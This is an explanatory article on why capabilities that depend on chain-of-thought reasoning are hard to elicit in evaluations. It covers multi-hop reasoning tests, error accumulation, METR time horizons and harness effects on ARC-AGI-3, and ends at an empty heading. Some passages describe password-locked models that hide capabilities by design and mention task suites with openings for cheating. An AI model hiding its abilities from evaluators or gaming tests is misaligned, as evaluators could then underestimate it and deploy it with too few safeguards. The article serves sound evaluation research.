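# Eliciting AI capabilities that depend on chain-of-thought reasoning: why it is difficult and whether better methods will close the gap

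## What it means to elicit an ability that depends on written reasoning

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors do this when they evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because a test score depends on how the tester ran the model as well as on the model. The tester's method matters most when a task takes many steps and the model does better if allowed to write them down.

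*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on trivia questions that chain facts together, so that the answer to one question becomes the input to the next. One two-hop question asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). One four-hop question starts with the age at which Che Guevara died and uses that number to pick an Academy Awards ceremony. It then takes the day of the month on which that ceremony's best actress was born, and asks which US state holds that place in the order of joining the union. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gets 99.7% of the individual facts right. When it had to answer without writing anything first, its accuracy on four-hop questions was at or near chance, like that of every other model in the study. With the same knowledge but the chance to reason first, it scored above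 95% on questions of every length.

### Terms

In the second run, Opus 4.5 wrote a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far, so every later step can use a result the model has written down. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the benefit to splitting a problem into steps that are each easy enough to need no reasoning.

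At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt. Reasoning models write a long one by default because their developers trained them to, usually with reinforcement learning. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI fine-tuned o1 on examples of reasoning and then optimised its chain of thought with reinforcement learning.

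Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task, including any reasoning steps. It requires a person or another model that can produce good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so it requires only a way to score answers. Developers use both methods to build models. Evaluators use them for elicitation because a little extra training sometimes brings out performance that no prompt did.

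A harness is the software around a model in a test. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and context management, and the loop that calls the model again after each action. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as a language model plus a system that supplies context, runs code, returns feedback and organises retries. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a weak harness can make a strong model look weak.

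The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance in an evaluation and the best performance obtainable from the same model with stated resources. The definition specifies resources because the gap would otherwise have no definite size, since someone with more money, more time or access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) might always get better performance from the model.

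### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Anyone who says an evaluation fell short assumes that a model can have an ability it did not show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, they count a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator as reasonable, but not one that includes a French-English dictionary.

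For multi-step problems, an instruction to work step by step clearly passes this test, and a prompt that contains the full solution clearly fails it. A worked solution to a similar problem falls in between, and the definition is too imprecise to place it. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of no rigorous account of capabilities and did not claim to offer one.

The definition has an awkward consequence. To possess a capability is for at least one working prompt to exist, so a single success settles the matter. To lack it is for every reasonable prompt to fail, and an evaluator can only try some of them. When a working prompt exists but the developer or auditor doesn't know it, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability *hidden* from that party. (They then built models with abilities that were hidden by design, the password-locked models of the title.)

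Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much with this. A tester who had only run Opus 4.5 in answer-at-once mode could have asked ten thousand four-hop questions, measured its accuracy with a tight confidence interval, and confidently concluded that the model cannot chain four facts. That conclusion would have been wrong because the interval was correct only for that way of asking.

### Testing with and without written steps

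A reasoning-dependent capability is one that a model shows when it is allowed to write out intermediate steps and largely loses when it is not. Researchers can identify one by giving the same model the same tasks in both conditions and comparing its performance.

Chen and colleagues did this with 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs. The model was given the source code and an input and, without tools or any way to run the code, had to state the program's final output or the values of its variables at a chosen point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with reasoning set high and 25.2% with it off. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 63.8% to 8.6%, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 39.4% to 6.3%. When the task was to state the variables' values in the middle of a loop, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 52.8% to 0.2%, so its ability there depended almost entirely on reasoning.

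The comparison should use the same weights with reasoning on and off. If a company's reasoning model is compared with its separate chat model, any difference may come from the models rather than the reasoning. Qwen3, an earlier model in the same family, came with a built-in switch for its thinking mode, which *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) singles out as allowing a direct comparison within one model. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), comparisons across separately trained models suggested that reasoning badly damages a conversational trait called warm restraint, but switching reasoning on and off within 11 models produced no significant decline in any of them.

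Reasoning also has to be fully off in the "off" condition, and often it isn't quite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Chen and colleagues had to use the provider's minimal setting, and they could neither equalise computing budgets across modes nor fully observe them. Reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, capped the reply at 20 tokens, and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

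A correct answer without written steps can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the link between the start and end of a chain of facts without working out the intermediate answer. The dataset in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose two ends might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models could connect the facts without written steps in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

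Researchers need to elicit a model's best score without written reasoning as carefully as its best score with it. Otherwise, the comparison will overstate how much the model depends on writing. Greenblatt found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

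Which tasks gain most? DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in several modes across a wide range of benchmarks. A selection, in percent, with the gain in percentage points:

| Task | Non-think mode | High mode | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 62.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 33.0 |
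| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 16.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software as an agent) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 4.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 1.2 |

The mathematics figure probably understates how much written reasoning helps. DeepSeek's standard mathematics prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, even in non-think mode, so the model could still write out a solution. The solution had to be shorter because the context window was 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 in high mode. The small gain on software repair is harder to interpret. An agent that reads files, runs commands and sees the results already works in many steps, and those steps may provide some of the benefit of a chain of thought.

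*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed over 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, an older exam benchmark, chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign. By August 2025 the benefit had spread to more tasks. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found meaningful improvement on all but about 10% of the benchmarks it tracks. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved.

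The gain from written reasoning varies a lot between models. *ActuBench* (2026) reports a mean gain of about three and a half points across six pairs of standard and thinking variants on actuarial exam questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 went from 85% to 98%. The gain also depends on the task. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's web-search score in a multi-agent setup from 12.26% to 33.42% but did little for its long research reports, which already scored well. Reasoning can also lower scores, as it did on character-level text tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), where Qwen3.6-27B, with four examples in the prompt, got 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. The paper's explanation is that on tasks the model has nearly mastered, a written chain mostly adds variation in the format of the answer.

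Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model, so any list of such tasks holds only for particular models at a particular date. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed as a test the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Greenblatt ran that question 128 times each on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both got it right every time. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried 24 prompts on two OpenAI models with no reasoning tokens. One prompt asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 20 attempts, while its successor GPT-6 Astra got it right every time. On a question about the inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named,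 Astra's accuracy fell as the question required more steps. It scored 100% when the prompt named Belgrade, 70% when it had to identify the city from a description involving the Danube, and 20% when it also had to identify the river from Einstein's birthplace. The test was informal and used hand-picked questions, but the jump from 0% to 100% between Sol and Astra on identical wording is too large to be sampling noise.

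For the same reason, a score means little unless it is reported with the reasoning mode. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives an example from its own experiments. Further training appeared to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics by 16.7 points when both versions answered without thinking. With thinking on, the trained version scored 23.6 points below the original. Readers of published evaluations usually can't check which mode was used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of the academic literature, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. Among abstracts, the figure was 2.2%.

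### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People use "gap" for at least three quantities in this area, and evidence about one often turns up as evidence about another.

A model used in the default way performs worse than it does with the best known elicitation method. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 85% on exam questions with thinking switched off and 98% with it switched on. The gap can be very large. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an evaluation organisation, in which the choice of elicitation method mattered much more on certain agent tasks than the choice of model version. An evaluator can already measure this gap by running both conditions, and a careful evaluator can mostly avoid it.

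A later user of the same model could get more out of it than a careful evaluator did, with a better harness, a larger budget or a technique invented after the test. No one can measure this gap at the time of the test, because it depends on what later users will be able to do. What users can elicit also depends on their access to the model. The definition of possessing a capability given above covers only what a person could get by prompting, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out what fine-tuning could easily bring out for users who can fine-tune the model or hold its weights.

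Safety decisions depend mostly on this gap between the evaluator and the later user. Developers' safety frameworks require stricter protections before release if a model scores above some level on a dangerous task. Poor elicitation nearly always lowers the score, so the likely mistake is releasing a model with too few safeguards. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the result could be a catastrophic deployment decision.

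The 62 points that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gains on competition mathematics measure how much more that task depends on written reasoning than factual recall does, where the gain is one point. They belong to neither gap, because an evaluator who runs the model with reasoning on loses none of them. They do show how much a score can depend on getting the reasoning right, and they make it plausible that later users will also find more missed ability in mathematics, programming and other long-chain tasks than elsewhere. But an ability could depend entirely on chain of thought and still be easy to elicit, if switching the reasoning on were enough.

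## Why abilities that take many steps are harder to bring out

Turning on reasoning was enough for the trivia chains because Claude Opus 4.5 then got nearly every link right. Longer tasks often need more. Small error rates add up over the steps, and there are far more ways to reason towards an answer than there are answers. When an attempt fails, the score alone isn't enough to tell where it went wrong, or whether the model has the ability at all. These problems arise because the model has to work through the steps one at a time, and there are mathematical reasons why it can't always skip them.

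### What written steps add to the computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence before it produces the next token, however hard the question is. Work that splits into parallel parts fits within this limit, but a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result may not. The model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, because it reads them back as input and starts again at the bottom of the stack.

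*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, even if the gates form one long chain. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought helped greatly on tasks that are hard to compute in parallel, such as repeated squaring, especially in networks with few layers.

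According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a model gains little from chain of thought if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it still can't determine in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps instead grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can solve more inherently sequential problems.

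These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find. They also don't establish how many reasoning steps a real model can take before it has to write them down. Large models have many layers, and GPT-6 Astra already links several facts without writing any of them down.

Some direct evidence supports the theory's account of how trained models use their written tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that the tokens store intermediate values much as a program's variables do, though the experiments covered only two synthetic tasks and one small model. Extra tokens can also help without containing any reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), suitably trained transformers did better on certain parallelisable problems when they produced filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. The dots let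 the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't feed a result back into the first layer, as a long sequential calculation requires.

### How errors accumulate

A model that builds on its own written results also builds on its own mistakes. Suppose a task takes n steps, all of them necessary, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of how the others went. It then completes the task with probability pⁿ:

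| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An evaluator with a hundred one-step questions could easily miss an increase in per-step accuracy from 95% to 99%. On a 20-step task, the same increase raises the success rate from 36% to 82%. The length of task that the model can complete half the time rises from about 13 steps to about 69. A clearer prompt or a better tool that removes four errors in every hundred steps could therefore look like a new ability, and a poorly designed harness that adds four could hide an existing one.

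### Checking the arithmetic against real agents

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the model never repairs a mistake. METR's data on software tasks allow a rough check. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It reports each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes with a given probability.

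Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives every agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 h.

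A constant failure rate implies that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, with horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this within the margin of error. He also found that his curve fitted the data about as well overall as METR's, with one free parameter instead of two. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already showed a wider gap than a constant rate implies, with 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons across models.

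Claude Opus 4.5 departed much further from the constant-failure-rate prediction. Its 50% horizon on METR's original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. METR reported 27 minutes, in a statement reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. At a constant failure rate, the model would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's curve gives 80%.

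One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull survival curve, which lets the failure rate change over time. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and anything below 1 means a falling one. Every model's shape parameter was below 1, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human testers' was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its shape parameter was similar to other models', but METR's figures put its 80% horizon at 9% of its 50% horizon. A shape parameter of 0.6 would put it at about 15%.

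The same numbers could also arise if the failure rate stays constant during each task but tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks at every length and 30 minutes on the other 40%. It would succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, just as METR reported for Opus 4.5. Lengthening the harder tasks lowers the agent's overall success rate mainly when they are short, because it already fails nearly all of them once they last several hours.

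Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works it out for METR's type of curve. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the whole curve. So can a mixture in which the rate rises during each task. (The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants carried out much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it.)

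METR's tasks do seem to differ a lot in how hard they are for their length. A reanalysis posted on LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. According to a commenter on the reposted METR statement, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. No single failure rate per minute, whether constant or falling, could produce that. The samples are small, though. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The time a task takes people is also a poor measure of how many steps it involves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30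 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes.

Running the same task several times gives better evidence. If an agent succeeds in half its runs at some task length and luck decides every run, two runs at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent instead always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, both runs will succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if only task length and chance mattered. According to the FAQ on METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

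Zhao used the repeated runs to test whether failure rates fall within tasks and found no model for which they clearly did. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising rate. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that difficult tasks are equally common at every length. On METR's newer suite, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions.

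METR's fitting method also widens the gap between the two horizons. METR fits a logistic curve with two parameters, the 50% horizon and a slope, and reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. METR also found that a mistaken penalty term had been flattening all its curves, which lowered 80% horizons generally and raised 50% horizons for strong models. It corrected this in March 2026, after publishing the Opus 4.5 figures. Errors in the estimated task times probably lower 80% horizons too.

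The measurement was also imprecise. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27 minutes. This comparison is rough, because a different sample of tasks would have changed both horizons, but it shows that one model's ratio is weak evidence. Newer models don't provide a better test, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

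The evidence suggests that no single failure rate applies to every task, but it leaves open whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through one task. An evaluator can learn more from whether an agent's results on a task are mixed or uniform than from the shape of the curve. If the agent sometimes succeeds, a small gain in reliability per step should raise its score roughly as the table shows. If it fails every time, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, and the evaluator should look for a systematic cause, such as a missing skill or a fault in the test.

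### More paths than answers

A model that guesses on a four-option exam question has a one in four chance of being right. A problem that takes 20 steps, with three plausible moves at each, has about 3.5 billion possible paths, even if the final answer is a single whole number. Many of these paths may be valid, so the count overstates the difficulty. The difficulty depends on the share of valid paths among those the model is likely to take, and that share can be tiny even when the model could carry out every step of a valid path.

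The count grows like this only if later moves depend on earlier ones. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a tester could split them among a thousand solvers. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In such a task, an unhelpful early choice changes every situation the agent meets afterwards.

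Effective prompts are harder to find for tasks that take many steps. On an exam question, an evaluator who tries ten wordings has a fair chance of finding one that gets the model to answer correctly. On a long task, the wording has to steer the model towards a workable approach and keep it there, and all ten wordings may lead to the same bad first step. Running the model many times with the same prompt has a similar weakness, since most attempts may begin the same way.

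### One score for many steps

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time. So will a model that performs 19 steps perfectly and fails the remaining one 64% of the time. The first model needs to make fewer mistakes throughout, perhaps with a prompt that tells it to check its work, while the second may need only one missing piece of information. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell which remedy to try, and if they try neither, they will report that both models are equally weak.

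The same lack of detail slows down reinforcement learning, where a single grade may have to cover thousands of tokens.

Evaluators can learn more by grading intermediate steps. In the program-tracing test, models had to give the values of variables in the middle of a loop, and these could be graded because there was a correct value for every point in the program. Few long tasks have a single correct state at each step. A software repair, for example, can go through many different intermediate states and still succeed.

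The usual alternative is to read what the model did. For METR's original paper, researchers read 31 randomly chosen failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 by another model, and sorted the failures by type. They concluded that newer models adapted much better after a mistake than earlier ones, which tended to repeat the failed action, but that agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information. Success rates alone would not have revealed these patterns, but reading 63 transcripts takes a lot of work and still gives only a small sample.

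*Let's Think Dot by Dot* warns that the intermediate tokens in a chain of thought may describe reasoning unrelated to the computation that produces the answer. The first wrong sentence is therefore a good clue to where an attempt failed, but it doesn't prove that the attempt failed there.

### Failures that look alike

Most long tasks end in a pass or a fail, and a fail can come from causes that have nothing to do with each other:

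| Cause of the zero | What the transcript typically shows | What might change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | Serious attempts that break down at the same point under many prompts | Teaching the model something new |
| Refusal | The model declines, or gives a deliberately vague answer | Different wording, or training that removes the refusal |
| Cut-off answer | Work that stops at a token or time limit | A larger budget |
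| Formatting error | A correct result that the grader or a tool couldn't read | Clearer instructions, or a more tolerant grader |
| Poor strategy | Competent steps in a plan that couldn't work | Advice on method, better tools or more attempts |

Every cause of failure other than inability makes the model look weaker than it is, and each is more likely on a long task. A longer answer is more likely to reach the token limit, and an agent that makes a hundred tool calls has a hundred chances to get the format wrong. If 1% of its calls are malformed, 63% of its runs will contain at least one. Whether that ends the run depends on whether the harness reports the error and lets the agent try again.

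Running a model on the same task repeatedly doesn't show whether it fails because it lacks the ability, has too few tokens or refuses. A token limit that is too low for the task will stop the model every time, as will a consistent refusal, so either can look like inability. GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks around its time horizon, and all three causes could in principle have contributed.

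METR's procedure includes several checks for this. Before the main evaluation, its staff try the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness and adjust it to remove spurious failures. They then launch six runs per task, about a thousand in all, and afterwards check whether the model had enough tokens. The tasks themselves are sometimes flawed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the January 2026 revision of its suite changed or removed dozens of tasks, generally because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for cheating. An evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, though the runs alone should need only about a day.

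### When long tasks are easy to elicit

More steps don't always make an ability harder to bring out. A demonstration shows the model every step, so the model doesn't have to find them by trial and error, and the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which step the model gets wrong. A worked solution to a long problem also gives the model far more to imitate than a single-letter answer on an exam such as MMLU.

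The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are an extreme case. The researchers trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and a weak model's answers when it didn't. The strong model had therefore already written good demonstrations for every task, however many steps the task took.

Tasks in real evaluations vary both in how many steps they take and in how many worked examples exist, so the ability to do a shorter task could well be harder to elicit. A routine accounting task may take forty steps, but textbooks are full of worked examples. A new kind of cyberattack may take only five, but if nobody on the evaluation team has carried one out, the team has no example to show the model.

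## Prompts, tools and context management

An evaluator who has no worked examples to train on, or no access to the model's weights, can still change almost everything else about the test, including the wording of the task, how long the model reasons, which tools it has, and what information carries over between steps. The oldest of these methods is to prompt the model to write out its reasoning.

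### Asking for the reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when language models usually answered without writing out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) tested prompts containing eight worked examples with the steps written out. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's largest PaLM model scored about 57% with these examples, up from about 18% with examples that gave only answers. Small models gained nothing or got worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

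Later that year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step" (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). An OpenAI model of the time went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on another set of arithmetic problems. The sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. An evaluator who didn't know to add it would have reported scores about a quarter as high.

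The answer format mattered for the same reason. If a model could reason only in its visible reply, instructions to give just a number left it no room to reason. If it did reason, the grader had to find the answer in a paragraph of text. Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the answer.

Reasoning models do most of this automatically. They write the chain of thought first, usually hidden from the user, and then reply in the required format. Format can still distort a score. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) in which the ranking of models on mathematical reasoning changed with prompt formatting, random seeds, sampling settings and hardware.

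An evaluator therefore rarely has to ask a current model to reason. On a task with many actions, what happens to the reasoning afterwards can matter much more than whether the prompt asks for it.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, scores a model on how many levels it clears and how few actions it needs compared with people. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% of the credit for that level. A model that wastes actions because it keeps forgetting what it has learned can therefore win a game and still score almost nothing.

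When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for it on the same day. The figures below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet and uses for official scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
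| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, at $17,332 to $23,457 each, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 for the Standard runs. The two harnesses differ in what information stays available to Astra. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and replace older parts of a long conversation with a condensed version, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

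OpenAI had investigated the same problem two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 13.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same conclusion.

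This fits the theoretical account of why written steps help. If the harness deletes the chain of thought after each action, the model can build on it within an action but has to start again at the next one.

Astra's results also show that tuning one setting at a time can mislead evaluators. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. An evaluator who tried all six effort levels would have seen the gains shrink near the top and might reasonably have concluded that Astra was close to its limit, even though another 37 points were available with the Provider Adapter. Effort hardly mattered under the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to none scored 34 points higher there than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

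The 96.7% is evidence against the simplest explanation, that Astra did better because it could reread its private reasoning, since with reasoning off it should have had little to reread. Compaction may account for much of the gain, or Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies. ARC Prize changed both memory features together, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

Visible reasoning might also explain the oddest result in the table, which is that the model scored almost 18 points higher with no reasoning than at low effort under the Standard harness. With no private reasoning, a model has to think in text that the harness may keep, whereas at low effort it does some of its thinking privately and loses it. This is a guess, and chance may have contributed, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. Chance could easily explain why high effort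 beat max by about a point under the Provider Adapter, but it is a poor explanation for a gap of more than 35 points at every effort level.

Evaluators don't always have time to compare settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified ARC-AGI-3 score for the Anthropic model only at high effort (30.16%), because the testing window was short.

### Tools and longer-lasting memory

Several teams have gone further than retaining the model's own reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tested models in ordinary coding agents and in a harness of their own. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes another, called NOOA. Along with the scores that OpenAI published, their results give five figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games:

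| Harness | What the model has to work with | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Prize's official harness | Its past moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Files, lasting notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| NOOA | A memory system and instructions for modelling each game | 85.1% |
| Schema | Programs that predict the game, and tools to check and search them | 96.7% |

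The exact order of the top few rows means little, because the runs differ in time limits and spending as well as in design, and anyone can practise on public games. Still, the gap between the first and last rows, all for one model, is larger than the gap ARC Prize found between Sol and its successor. In that comparison, which used the Standard harness on the Semi-Private games for both models, Sol scored 7.8% and its successor 62.7%.

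Schema makes the model write its understanding of a game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without using moves in the real game. When the model carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

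Zeng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when prose notes replaced the program, 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 52.4% without the check during play.

The game records show how each kind of support helps. On one level with connecting pieces, the agent with prose notes kept going back over how the connections worked and needed 1,219 actions, against 279 with a program. On another level, the agent without planning tools seems to have understood the rules, since its program had passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65. In a third case, an agent without the check during play wrongly assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 actions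 after the first sign that its model of the game was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Code tools also keep small errors from accumulating over a long route. A search program written by the model applies the same rules at every step, but a mistake in the program will spoil every route it finds. Checking the program against recorded moves can catch such a mistake.

A good harness can also replace some reasoning effort. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, another test of finding hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra won 19 at medium effort in Schema but needed maximum effort to win as many in a basic harness.

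### Instructions and the agent loop

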